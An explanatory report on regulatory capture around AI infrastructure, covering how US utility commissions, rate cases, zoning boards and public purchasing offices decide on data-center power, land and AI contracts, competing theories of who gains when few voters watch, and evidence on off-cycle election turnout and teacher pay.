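# Regulatory capture and AI: utility commissions, zoning boards and public purchasing bodies

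## Which public bodies decide on AI's power, land and contracts

AI models run in data centers, large buildings full of computers, and the largest planned ones would each use as much electricity as a city. Data center owners need power, land with the right zoning, and customers. In the United States, all of these often depend on state and local bodies that few people follow. A state commission sets the price of electricity, a county board decides whether a field can become an industrial site, and a school district or police department decides whether to buy AI products. When an industry, by its own efforts, repeatedly turns such decisions away from the public interest and towards its own, this is usually called regulatory capture.

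The companies with the most at stake are cloud companies, data center developers, and AI model developers such as OpenAI. Electric utilities side with them on many questions, because a utility earns more when it builds more to serve them. They can still disagree about price, since data center owners want cheap power and utilities want to charge more for it.

### State utility commissions

Private electricity companies hold a monopoly over the wires in their territory. Each state therefore has a utility commission, usually with three to seven members, that approves the rates these companies charge and the investments they make. The commission's name varies by state. Georgia has a Public Service Commission, Minnesota a Public Utilities Commission and Arizona a Corporation Commission.

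Voters elect utility commissioners in ten states, and officials appoint them in the other forty, according to Ballotpedia's *Nine states are holding public utility commission elections this year* (2026). *How Georgia supercharged sleepy utility board elections* (Skibell, 2026) lists the ten as Alabama, Arizona, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, North Dakota, Oklahoma and South Dakota. In Nebraska, however, public bodies and cooperatives run the electric utilities, and the elected commission does not set their rates.

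Elsewhere a governor usually appoints the commissioners, often with the state senate's consent. In South Carolina the legislature chooses them, and it met to fill four seats on March 4, 2026, according to the South Carolina Public Service Commission's *New Commissioners Elected to PSC* (2026). In Tennessee the governor shares the appointments with the speakers of the two legislative chambers, and in Massachusetts a cabinet secretary makes them with the governor's approval, according to the Platte Institute's *Research Note*. In Washington, D.C., the mayor appoints the commissioners, according to ILSR, a group that campaigns for local control of energy. Voters have indirect influence in most of these places. Ballotpedia counted 30 appointed commissions in 2026 for which some or all of the appointing officials were up for election.

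Two of a utility commission's powers matter especially to AI firms. It approves large-load tariffs, which set special rates and contract terms for very big electricity users. Such a tariff might require a data center to pay for most of the power it reserved even if it uses much less. The commission also decides whether a utility may build a power plant and charge customers for it. In late 2025 Georgia's commission let Georgia Power add 9,885 megawatts, about 80 percent of it for new large customers such as data centers, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission (2026). The commission has no say over whether or where anyone builds a data center.

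### How a rate case turns costs into bills

A utility that wants to charge more starts a rate case, a trial-like proceeding before the commission. The Arizona Corporation Commission's *What's Next in the APS Rate Case* (2026) divides it into eight steps:

1. The utility files an application.
2. The commission's staff reviews it and determines whether it is eligible.
3. The commission sets a hearing schedule.
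4. Other parties apply to join the case as intervenors.
5. The parties gather evidence from one another, and the public sends in comments.
6. An administrative law judge hears witnesses under oath and cross-examination.
7. The judge drafts a recommended order.
8. The commissioners discuss the draft in an open meeting, amend it if they wish, and vote.

The Arizona case, about the utility Arizona Public Service, drew more than two dozen intervenors, and the commission expected the hearing alone to take about eight weeks. In many states one intervenor is a consumer advocate, a public office with staff and legal standing to argue for household customers. The company bears the burden of proof. In Minnesota, where the commission generally has ten months to decide, a utility can't charge customers for a cost unless it shows that the cost is necessary and reasonable. The Minnesota Public Utilities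 Commission's *General Rate Cases* says that the commission regularly refuses costs on these grounds.

What the parties argue over is mostly the inputs to one formula:

revenue needed = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × invested capital)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation is the part of each plant's original cost that customers pay back every year. Invested capital, or the rate base, is what the utility spent on plants and lines, minus the depreciation customers have already paid and some smaller adjustments. The allowed return combines the interest the company owes its lenders with the return on equity, the profit rate the commission allows on shareholders' money.

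The Institute of Public Utilities' *Handout on Revenue Requirements and RB/ROR* (2017) uses a hypothetical utility with operating costs of 37, depreciation of 8, taxes of 14 and invested capital of 300, which can be read as millions of dollars. Half of the capital is debt at 8 percent and half is equity at 10 percent, so the overall return is 9 percent, or 27. The utility therefore needs 37 + 8 + 14 + 27 = 86 in revenue. The commission then splits that sum among households, businesses and industry, and divides each group's share by the electricity it expects the group to use. If the utility sold 860 million kilowatt-hours, the average price would be 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

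The shareholders' 15 million in this example comes entirely from the last term. A utility normally passes its fuel bill on at cost, but it earns a profit on every dollar of plant that the commission counts as invested capital. If the toy utility spends 100 on a new power plant for a data center, shareholders gain another 5 a year. Suppose the plant, with its fuel, staff and taxes, adds 20 a year to the revenue needed. If the data center pays 20, other customers' bills don't change. If its tariff brings in only 14, the other customers must pay the remaining 6, which raises their bills by about 7 percent. Shareholders get their 5 in both cases. So the utility has a reason to want the plant whoever pays for it, and the dispute over cost is left to the data center's owner and the other customers.

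Small changes in a utility's allowed profit rate can also be worth millions of dollars a year. Allowed returns on equity for electric utilities averaged 9.84 percent in 2025 and 9.71 percent in cases decided in the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). In a pending Wisconsin case, the utility is asking for 9.90 percent, up from 9.80. The increase would be worth roughly $2.3 million a year before tax, based on the commission staff's figure of $4.05 billion in invested capital and the company's proposed 56 percent equity share. Commissioners have limited room to refuse. Arizona's commission holds that rejecting an application merely to keep rates from rising would violate the state constitution, because utilities and their customers are both entitled to just and reasonable rates.

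### Power boards, councils and purchasing offices

Utility commissions mainly regulate private companies. Roughly 2,000 American communities have a publicly owned electric utility, and about 900 rural electric cooperatives belong to their customers. Minnesota's commission regulates neither group, except for cooperatives that choose to come under it, and Georgia's commission regulates only one electric company, Georgia Power. Where a commission doesn't regulate a utility, a local board sets the rates, so the people selling the power also regulate its price.

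In a city-owned utility, that board may be the city council or a panel that the mayor appoints. Residents of a public power district elect its directors, and members of a cooperative elect theirs, normally with one vote per member and often at an annual meeting. These boards affect AI firms by deciding whether to sign supply contracts with data centers, and on what terms. Their elections can be hard fought. The Salt River Project is a public utility in central Arizona where landowners elect the board, and votes for most seats are weighted by acreage. Ballotpedia reports that national groups put money into its April 2026 election, and that candidates aligned with a clean-energy slate won a majority.

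Local governments decide how land is used. The country has about 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, and voters elect nearly all of their governing councils or boards. The mayor or council usually appoints a planning commission, often made up of volunteers. Many places also appoint a board of zoning appeals, which can grant exceptions to the zoning rules. A typical data center needs a rezoning, say from farmland to industrial use. The developer applies, the planning staff write a report, the planning commission holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council votes. Some officials may have known about the project for months before the hearing, under nondisclosure agreements with the company. Counties in Texas mostly lack the power to zone.

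The buyers of AI systems are the most scattered group. They include state technology departments, city purchasing offices, about 12,500 independent school districts and around 18,000 police agencies. Voters elect most school boards and most county sheriffs. Police chiefs, purchasing officers and state technology chiefs are appointees or career staff, and a council or board generally has to approve their larger contracts. A typical decision is whether a school district should buy an AI tutor, or whether a police department should buy software that drafts officers' reports. Public purchasing rules usually require competing bids above a certain price, but most also allow a contract without competing bids, called a sole-source purchase, when the buyer can argue that only one vendor can meet its needs.

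Other countries divide the work differently, and hardly any elect their energy regulators. A British minister appoints the board of Ofgem, which regulates energy companies across Great Britain. European Union law requires each member state to have an energy regulator independent of both government and industry, whose board members serve fixed terms of five to seven years, renewable once. Local councils commonly decide on buildings, as in America, but national governments often have more power to take over the decision on a big project. In England, a developer can appeal a refusal to a national inspectorate, and a minister can call in an application and decide it. Most research on capture in such bodies concerns the United States.

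### What counts as capture

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies of industry influence over American agencies, complain that observers reach for it to explain almost any regulatory failure. Their own definition, which the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, is stricter. Regulation must move consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who wants to show capture in this sense has to establish three things:

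1. a public interest that one can state independently of the dispute;
2. a shift in the body's decisions away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action by the industry that caused the shift.

The public interest is hard to define, but Carpenter, in an essay on ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. For a utility commission, that means "just and reasonable" rates; for a purchasing office, the rules on open competition and value for money; and for a zoning board, the county's land-use plan. These standards are loose. For example, a return on equity of 9.5 percent and one of 10 percent could both pass as just and reasonable, though the difference might be worth millions.

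Most claims of regulatory capture fail because they don't establish what caused the decision. If a commission lets a utility charge households for a power line that only a data center uses, the commissioners may have believed a forecast of other new customers who never came. Or the governor who appointed them may have won office by promising to bring in investment. Neither is capture unless the utility or the data center's owner was behind the decision. Carpenter and Moss give an old example of weak evidence. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator, because he expected it to come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have since quoted the letter as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but it shows only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted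 they would. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter in the same book, argues more generally that many studies find agency decisions line up with industry wishes, but few can show that capture is the reason.

Carpenter's scale of capture runs from weak, where a body favours the industry a little too much, to strong, where the industry in effect writes the policy.

Bribery, the crime of paying for an official act, is narrower than capture. A single bribe for one vote need not amount to capture, and capture can go on for years by legal means. Ordinary lobbying is also different from capture. A cloud company that testifies in a rate case is using a right that its opponents also have, and it may win because it has the better argument. Evidence that such efforts repeatedly pull decisions away from the standard in the law would count towards capture.

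People can easily mistake a decision they dislike for capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, asked interest groups about 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Even when given a common definition, groups that had taken part in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether it was captured, and those that had not got their way were more likely to say it was. Politicians do the same. After two Democrats won seats on Georgia's utility commission in 2025, an Alabama senate leader said that "environmental extremists" had "captured" it. By that usage, almost any election the speaker's side lost would count as capture.

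Carpenter and Moss had regulators in mind, but their test also applies to public buyers such as school districts, which do not regulate the companies that sell them software. For these buyers, purchasing law is the standard and the vendor takes the place of the industry.

### How many people know these bodies exist

Visibility is how far voters know that a body exists, what it decides and who sits on it. The best figures concern utility commissions and come from PowerLines, a group that campaigns for lower utility bills, which had the polling company Ipsos survey national samples of adults in two successive years. In the first survey, of 2,036 people in March 2025, 60 percent said they were not familiar with the agency that oversees their utility. Around nine in ten could not name it correctly, according to PowerLines' *Skyrocketing Utility Bills Nationwide Leave American Consumers Feeling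 Stressed, Powerless*. Naming the agency is hard because the names vary from state to state, and some of those people surely knew that a state body sets the rates. But the easier question, about familiarity, probably overstates how much the public knows. In Ipsos' *Most Americans report higher electricity, gas bills compared to a year ago* (2025), 39 percent claimed to be familiar with the agency, about four times the share who could name it.

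A year later that figure was 42 percent, according to Ipsos' *Three in four concerned their gas/electric utility bill will increase this year* (2026). Each survey had a margin of error above two points, so the rise may be noise. Only 11 percent called themselves very familiar. Private companies serve most American electricity customers, yet just 28 percent of respondents said their electricity or gas utility was private, and 30 percent did not know. Many people would therefore have trouble working out whether a commission or a local board sets their rates. Opinion changed much more than familiarity did, with the share who thought their state government did a good job of protecting them in utility regulation falling from 38 to 29 percent.

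Both surveys came before the November 2026 elections, when control of Georgia's commission changed hands and outside groups spent millions of dollars on commission races, as Krugman (2026) reports in *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions*. Awareness may well be higher now in the states that held these races. Pollsters seldom ask the same questions about planning commissions or purchasing offices.

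Voters would also have many posts to keep track of. The United States has more than 500,000 elected officials, and voters choose the vast majority of them in off-cycle elections, held on a different day from state and national general elections (Anzia 2013, *Timing and Turnout*). Far fewer people vote on those days. Elected utility commissioners are usually on the general-election ballot, but they are listed below the major contests, and some voters leave that part blank. Power district and cooperative boards more often hold elections on their own date, as the Salt River Project did in April. Anzia's figures are more than a decade old, and California has since pushed many of its cities to vote in November of even-numbered years, so the off-cycle share is probably somewhat lower today.

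## Three views of who gains when few people are watching

Few people follow most of the bodies that decide on electricity, land and contracts for AI, and writers on regulation disagree about who benefits. Some expect the best-organized party to win, which in a rate case is usually a company. Others think AI firms lose more often than their size suggests, because officials fear voters and because people who live near a data center can organize too. A third group doubts that the level of public attention has much effect on who wins, and looks at the procedures each body has to follow.

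### The organized side wins

Suppose a utility commission has to decide who pays for a new power line, and one possible ruling would transfer $50 million from a million households, $50 each, to a single firm. The firm might spend $2 million on lawyers and expert witnesses, which is worthwhile if it raises the firm's chance of winning by more than four percentage points. A household that wants to resist has to hear about the case, understand it and give up a working day for the hearing. If that costs the equivalent of $100, attending isn't worth it even for someone who is certain to change the commissioners' minds.

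Households could match the firm's $2 million by pooling $2 each. If a campaign of that size cut the firm's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, the average household would gain $10. But one household's $2 is a millionth of the campaign, so giving it is worth about a thousandth of a cent to that household. A household also shares in any victory whether or not it gives. Each one therefore has a reason to let others give, which economists call the free-rider problem.

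In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will not act for their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is, unless somebody compels them or gives each of them a separate reason to join. The big American lobbies of his day fit this pattern. Labor unions could often make membership a condition of a job, and the American Medical Association offered doctors journals and help against malpractice suits. Their political power was a by-product of these other activities. In an industry of a few firms, each firm has enough at stake to help pay for a lobby without any such inducement, and a very large firm with an interest of its own is a "group of one" with nobody to free-ride on. As an illustration, Olson cited the political scientist V. O. Key, who wrote that lobbyists for electric utilities are always at work while lobbyists for their customers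 seldom appear.

The economist George Stigler drew on Olson's point that compact groups of producers organize better than consumers do (ProMarket, 2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. They want the state to use its power to compel people, which no company has, to give them cash, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or hold back rival products while helping products that go with their own. Airlines, for example, lobbied for federal spending on airports. By the same reasoning, a cloud company would want the public to pay for transmission lines.

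In Stigler's account, industries exchange votes and resources such as campaign money for these favors. An official who turns down ten industries faces ten well-funded opponents at the next election, and public gratitude won't make up for them because few voters noticed. Stigler thought this inattention was reasonable, since learning about a policy that costs someone a few dollars a year takes more effort than the savings are worth.

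Stigler's best evidence came from the limits every state put on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks. He found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, and in states where the average rail haul was long, so that trucks took less of the railroads' business. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. He ran a similar test on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and architects, but called the results not robust.

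Carpenter and Moss object to Stigler's advice that researchers infer a law's purpose from who gained by it. Every law makes somebody better off, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. Stigler's article has still shaped most later writing on regulatory capture, though the phrase never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

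Anzia extends the argument from hearings to elections. According to a City Journal essay on this research, the few people who vote in an off-cycle election tend to have a stake in the result: homeowners, developers, city employees, business owners, members of organized groups. Each supporter a group brings to the polls then counts for more. In a town with 20,000 eligible voters, a group that reliably turns out 600 of them would have 6 percent of the vote if 10,000 people voted. If only 3,000 voted, it would have 20 percent, enough to decide many contests. A group gains most when its rivals are weak. Anzia's own findings mostly concern teachers, police officers and firefighters, who earn more where elections are off-cycle.

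AI firms don't have 600 such voters. A finished data center employs few people, so low turnout helps its owner only if the owner has allies with staff or members in the town, such as the utility or the construction unions, or pays for campaigning.

People who worry about AI firms add that these companies have advantages in size and speed that a trucking company lacks. A single data center can reshape a utility's building plans, and the legal bill for any one hearing is trivial next to a project worth billions of dollars. A developer who is talking to several counties at once can press each of them to decide quickly, while opponents need months to hire experts and read a load forecast. Under a nondisclosure agreement, neighbors may not know the forecast exists. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter on interest groups, lists speed and stealth among the tactics for a contest in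 which only the proponents have organized.

Local officials are also short of expertise. Volunteers on a planning commission may be judging their first data center, while the developer's engineers have presented dozens. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of Moss and Carpenter's book, summarizes two relevant arguments. Nolan McCarty holds that in complicated fields, even officials who want only to serve the public may have to rely on the industry for information. James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which officials absorb an industry's outlook so fully that they believe advancing the industry's agenda serves the public.

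Railroads had some of these advantages too. They were enormous, and they played towns off against one another over where the tracks would go. The claim is that AI firms have all of these advantages at once, and use them in dealing with boards that were never set up to judge projects of this size.

### AI firms are often the weaker side

The economist Sam Peltzman accepted most of Stigler's reasoning but assumed officials have a different goal. In his *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), officials seek the largest majority they can get instead of selling their decisions to one buyer, and they lose support by angering customers as well as by disappointing the industry. If M is an official's political support, p is the price customers pay and π is the industry's profit, then M falls as p rises and grows as π rises, and the official picks the price that maximizes M(p, π).

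Suppose customers buy 100 − p units of electricity at price p, and each unit costs 20 to produce. Profit is then (p − 20) × (100 − p), which peaks at 1,600 when the price is 60. If the official cuts the price from 60 to 59, the company loses 1 in profit, while customers, who were buying 40 units, save at least 40. Few politicians would pass up that trade, so the price stays below what the company would choose. Raising the price from 20 to 21, however, costs customers about 80 and gives the company 79. If thousands of customers share the 80, they may not complain, and the company will remember its gain. The price therefore tends to settle above cost and below the monopoly level, at a point that depends on how angry customers are likely to get and how much help the industry can offer.

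In this model an industry only ever gets part of what it wants, and public anger pushes the price down. Peltzman also expected officials to split any jump in a utility's costs between customers and shareholders. An AI firm that wants cheap power when bills are rising is therefore asking commissioners to use up political support they may not have.

Peltzman has restated Stigler's claim in less absolute terms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), and a critic on ProMarket calls Stigler's famous sentence an overclaim. Peltzman also points out that a rule made for good reasons can favor large firms. Established drug companies, for example, can more easily afford to prove a new drug safe and effective than small innovators can. Similarly, a school district that requires costly security audits from AI vendors might have only the largest ones left to choose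 from. That would help those vendors, but it would be capture only if they had pushed for the rule.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought theories like Stigler's were misguided, and in the late 1970s he sent students to study how agencies worked, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The resulting book covers nine programs, including state regulation of electric utilities. DeLong's (1982) review of the book, *Models of Regulation*, reports Wilson's conclusion that a single explanation of regulatory politics is about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. Wilson argued that the politics of a decision depends on whether its benefits and its costs fall on a few people or on many, and he classified decisions accordingly.

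| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name for it | A possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | Every household helps pay for one firm's power line |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | A large-load tariff makes data centers pay the full cost of their power |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | A county rezones a farm next to a housing estate |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A small charge on every bill funds a consumer advocate |

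The $50 million power line is an example of client politics, where Olson's and Stigler's arguments work best. If the project also lowered the value of 500 nearby homes by $20,000 each, the owners would lose $10 million in all, a fifth of what the million households lose on their bills. But each owner would give up a day worth $100 if doing so raised the chance of stopping the project by more than half a percentage point. The owners would therefore fill the hearing room, while the million households would stay away.

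Olson's theory leads to the same prediction, since the neighbors are a fairly small group with large stakes. Some of them may already pay compulsory dues to a homeowners' association, which could lobby as a by-product of its other work, as a union does. Research on zoning hearings has found that homeowners who oppose construction do a disproportionate share of the speaking, and the officials who listen to them usually live in the same town.

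Other opponents have their own lawyers. A factory whose electricity bill would rise by $5 million can afford to join the rate case. Stigler saw something similar in occupational licensing. Businesses have reason to resist higher prices, and licensed trades worked for them less often than unlicensed trades did.

Sorting a decision into Wilson's table can be hard, though. DeLong cites the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows who will gain and who will pay. Data centers often raise this problem, because households may pay for a new power plant only if the demand it was meant to serve fails to appear. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* avoids the difficulty by sorting issues according to which sides have organized. It treats the distribution of costs as partly a result of political fights. A losing side can try to change the contest by organizing people who have stayed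 out of it, as a candidate does by running for a utility commission on a promise of lower bills.

Officials may even heed people who never organize. Olson thought this idea hard to test, because if a group stays quiet, one can always say that the harm was too small to rouse it. In the teaching chapter's narrower version, politicians respond to an unorganized public when they think it might become angry enough to vote on the issue, and voters will punish them only if they can trace the harm to something the politicians did. Electricity bills are more likely to anger voters than to be traced to politicians, given how few people can name the agency that approves their rates. Gunnar Trumbull, whose case studies Moss and Carpenter discuss, goes further. He argues that consumers and other scattered groups organize much more often than people believe, and that they are influential because the public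 sees their claims as legitimate.

Olson also thought industries did best on narrow matters such as a tariff or a tax loophole, where nobody else had organized. But on questions that divide the whole country, they face unions, professional associations and farm groups, and business as a whole has no special advantage. Data centers were once a narrow matter but have become less so as outside groups have put millions of dollars into utility commission races.

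AI firms and developers argue instead that they ask for things a well-informed public would want. A data center is a very large taxable investment that brings few children into the local schools. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, funds a good part of its services by taxing them. Building a data center employs electricians and other tradespeople for months or years. A big customer can also lower other people's bills. The hypothetical utility described earlier needs $86 million a year from its customers. If a new plant for a data center adds $20 million to that and the data center pays $26 million, the other customers pay $80 million, about 7 percent less than before.

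On this account, a council that rejects such a project because a few dozen residents shouted at a meeting has failed the other residents. Carpenter and Moss's approach is compatible with this view, since they accept that interests other than the regulated industry can also bend a regulator's decisions. The firms also know more about electrical loads, cooling and software than most of the officials who regulate them or buy from them, and they present their dealings with those officials as help. McCarty partly agrees, arguing that relying on an industry for information may sometimes serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

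Regulators who try to please voters can also do harm. A power plant takes years to build and decades to pay off, and the utility can't get its money back once the plant is built. A commissioner facing an election can then cut the allowed return on equity and win credit for lower bills. Suppose shareholders put $50 million into a plant expecting 10 percent a year, and the commission later allows 8. Customers save $1 million a year, but the next time the utility needs $50 million, investors will demand a higher return or refuse, and any resulting blackouts may come after the commissioner has left office. Besley and Coate's model, in which elected regulators side with consumers more than appointed ones do, gives reason to worry about this in states that elect their utility commissions.

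### Rules matter more than attention

All these arguments turn mostly on who shows up, or might. A third camp asks what a body must do when nobody does.

If the commission decides on the power line in a rate case, the utility has to prove its claims, and in many states a consumer advocate argues for households that have never heard of the proceeding. A compulsory charge of $2 per household would give that advocate the $2 million that voluntary giving would not raise, and compulsion is one of Olson's remedies for large groups. A county board might instead settle a matter of the same value after months of talks under a nondisclosure agreement, with nobody required to argue the other side. Public attendance might be zero in both cases, but the firm would face an opponent only in the rate case.

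Moss and Carpenter supply much of the theory behind this view. They draw the line between weak and strong capture by asking whether the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. If not, the capture is strong, and the public would do better with no regulation, or with a new body and a new policy. The distinction comes down to simple arithmetic. Let B be the benefit of regulation, K its cost, and C the loss from capture. Regulation is worth keeping as long as

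B − K − C ≥ η

where η is the smallest net benefit that would justify having it at all. Suppose η is zero, and a commission saves customers $200 million a year compared with an unregulated monopoly and costs $20 million a year to run. If the industry secures the $50 million ruling on the power line against the public interest, a net benefit of $130 million remains. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is repair. Four such rulings in a year would cost $200 million and leave the public $20 million worse off than with no commission.

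Many of Stigler's followers took evidence of industry influence as reason enough to deregulate. Moss and Carpenter think this is usually a mistake, because they suspect strong capture is rare. But they measure capture against having no regulation at all, which is generous to regulators. Industry influence on the commission in the example could cost the public $179 million a year, and the commission would still count as only weakly captured. They concede in a footnote that a regulator could act wholly in an industry's interest and still count as weakly captured. As ProMarket puts it, weak capture still needs attention.

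They are optimistic because agencies differ. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three federal public health agencies with the bureau that oversees gun dealers. He found that the health agencies, which had built up their own scientific expertise, were more independent of the industries they regulate. Steven Croley, who studied how agencies write rules, argues that public notice and comment periods help weak groups most, because an industry would find ways to follow an agency's work even without formal notice, while public-interest lawyers and reporters would struggle to.

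Historians who check the record also find that some apparent cases of capture were not capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers blamed existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of improper influence by the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision, partly to keep costs down.

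People who trust rules to prevent capture disagree about which ones to use. The game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argue for dividing oversight among several regulators, because an industry then has to collude with each of them. McCarty's reasoning suggests the opposite for complicated fields, where several small offices may each know too little and rely on the industry even more.

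Moss and Carpenter count the press among the defenses against capture. One of their examples is the 1980 Superfund law on toxic waste, which Congress passed over the chemical industry's objections after national coverage of Love Canal, a neighborhood in New York State built on a chemical dump. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* makes a stronger claim, that capture can be seen as the natural result of too little public involvement in policymaking.

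The rules themselves are also often written with few people watching. According to City Journal, Democratic legislators in Washington State once proposed ending statewide elections in odd-numbered years. Progressive and voting-rights groups testified for the bill, and only the secretary of state and a few citizens spoke against it. Associations representing school boards, builders and public ports filed their opposition without testifying, and the bill never reached a committee vote.

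Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners. He wrote that the only way to get a different commission was to change its political support and to reward commissioners for something other than their services to the industry. Changing how commissioners are rewarded requires changing the rules, which puts him closer to Moss and Carpenter than his followers' enthusiasm for deregulation would suggest.

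### Where the views part on the facts

Researchers can check much of what divides these writers. The disputed questions are:

1. **Which organized groups gain when few people vote?** The case against AI firms is stronger if they or their allies are among the gainers, and weaker if the gains go to homeowners and public employees.
2. **Do elected utility commissioners decide differently from appointed ones?** Peltzman's reasoning suggests that commissioners who face voters directly will hold prices down. The worry about investment is that customers pay for this later.
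3. **Does campaign money, or the hope of a job in the industry, change what regulators decide?** Stigler's account depends on payment of some kind.
4. **Does an industry lose ground when the public starts to notice a utility commission?** Anyone who thinks the rules do most of the work should expect a smaller change than Peltzman would.
5. **Do zoning boards and local councils side with developers or with neighbors?** Here Olson's theory can support either answer, depending on how many people live nearby and how much each stands to lose.
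6. **Do vendors turn the public buying of AI systems to their own advantage?** A software contract has no neighbors to object to it, so this may be the closest thing to pure client politics.
7. **Which safeguards have held up against industry influence?** Moss and Carpenter's optimism rests on there being several.
8. **Does it help to move a decision to a higher level of government or a more expert body?** A state agency can afford engineers that a rural county can't, but it also gives a large firm one office to persuade where it once had dozens.

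## Does low turnout favor organized groups, and which ones

Turnout is much lower in off-cycle elections. Hajnal, Hartney and colleagues count more than a dozen studies of this in *Election Dates and Voter Knowledge*, and all of them found a big effect. Researchers agree much less about whether low turnout helps organized groups get their way. They have also mostly studied teachers and city employees, which are groups with many voters, unlike AI firms.

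### How many voters stay away

City Journal summarizes a Public Policy Institute of California study that found turnout in off-cycle city elections was 36 percentage points lower than in city elections held alongside a presidential race, and 21 points lower than in those held alongside a race for governor. Two other studies found a gap of 27 to 29 points between off-cycle and presidential-year elections. Voting by mail, by comparison, raises turnout by about two points in a typical year.

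*The Electoral and Policy Effects of Election Timing in City and County Governments* (de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw, 2026) has the widest data, covering 661 cities and 578 counties from 1990 to 2022. In mayoral elections that coincided with a national election (on-cycle elections), the number of votes averaged 29 percent of the city's population, compared with 14 percent in off-cycle elections. Cities that switched to on-cycle dates gained about 18 percentage points. The gain would be larger as a share of adults, because the population figure includes children.

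Typically 10 percent or fewer of on-cycle voters leave the local contests blank, according to Sightline, a Pacific Northwest think tank, so blank votes cancel only a small part of the turnout gain.

Off-cycle voters are older than on-cycle voters. In California city elections, voters over 65 cast about half the ballots in off-cycle races and 38 percent in on-cycle ones. Switching to on-cycle dates also lowered the white share of voters by about 7 points and raised the Hispanic share by about 4. It had no clear effect on the Democratic share.

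### What teachers gain

In *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups*, Anzia (2011) tests the argument that a group's supporters count for more when few other people vote. If two groups want opposite things, low turnout should help the larger and better organized one.

School boards are a good place to test this, because teachers' unions are usually the strongest group there and want the same thing everywhere, higher pay. Anzia took eight states in which some districts vote on-cycle and others off-cycle, which gave 672 districts with elected boards. A federal survey from 2003–04 supplied each district's pay scale. The model was, in simplified form:

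ln(salary) = b × off-cycle + district characteristics + state effect

"Off-cycle" is 1 if the district votes off-cycle and 0 otherwise, so b is roughly the proportional difference in pay. The state effect means that Anzia compared districts only with others in the same state. The district characteristics include enrollment, family income, how urban the district is and how much of its money comes from the state.

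Districts with off-cycle elections paid beginning teachers 1.5 percent more, teachers with a master's degree and ten years' experience 3.8 percent more, and those at the top of the scale 4.2 percent more. For California teachers in the middle group, this came to $2,072 a year. The premium grows with seniority, as one would expect if unions cause it, since other research finds that unions respond more to senior members.

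Anzia also tested whether teachers earn more in off-cycle districts because the people who vote there are richer and like spending money on schools, rather than because of the union. If so, superintendents, who have no union, should earn more there too. In Minnesota, off-cycle districts paid teachers 2 percent more but paid superintendents no more. Lower turnout was also associated with higher teacher pay in Minnesota, especially where turnout was already low. A fall in turnout from 10 to 5 percent of registered voters was associated with a 0.7 percent rise in average teacher pay, compared with 0.3 percent for a fall from 30 to 25 percent.

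Election timing still may not explain the higher pay, since a strong union might win both the election date and the pay it wants. Anzia controlled for the share of teachers who belonged to the main national union, which barely changed the estimates, but conceded that this was a crude measure of union strength.

In 2006 a Texas law made roughly one in five school districts there switch from off-cycle to on-cycle elections. This is a cleaner test because the districts didn't choose the change. Anzia (2012), in *The Election Timing Effect*, found that these districts then gave teachers significantly smaller raises, a difference of about 1 percent according to de Benedictis-Kessner and Warshaw's summary. The summary also covers work by Christopher Berry and Jacob Gersen on California school districts, where the change in pay was below 1 percent and depended on the method.

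So the effect on teachers' pay is probably real, but closer to 1 percent than to 4. For the California teacher above, who earned about $54,500, 1 percent would be $545 a year, a modest gain for one of the best-organized groups in local politics.

### Teachers' own votes rarely decide these elections

Anzia quotes a Michigan school board member who said that teachers could supply 1,600 of the 3,000 votes in a June election but were "a minor factor" if 16,000 people voted. Kogan, Lavertu and Peskowitz (2018), in *Election Timing, Electorate Composition, and Policy Outcomes*, checked how common this pattern is. They collected more than 10,000 school tax and bond referendums in California, Ohio, Texas and Wisconsin, and matched most of them to a national voter file that flags anyone who has held a state license to work in a school. They compared elections held on different dates within the same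 district.

School employees made up a larger share of the electorate when turnout was low, but rarely more than 10 percent. In California their share rose from about 2 percent in presidential elections to a little over 2 percent in special elections, which are held on their own date. In Ohio it rose from about 5.5 to 9.2 percent. These figures are probably too high because they include people who have left the profession.

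If every school employee in Ohio voted yes and everyone else split evenly, the margin of victory would equal the employees' share of the vote. Moving from a presidential to a special election would then add 3.7 points to the margin. The average referendum in each of the four states was decided by at least 8 points, but a few contests are close enough for this to matter. A 1997 school board race in California, for example, was decided by 89 votes, and district employees had cast 108.

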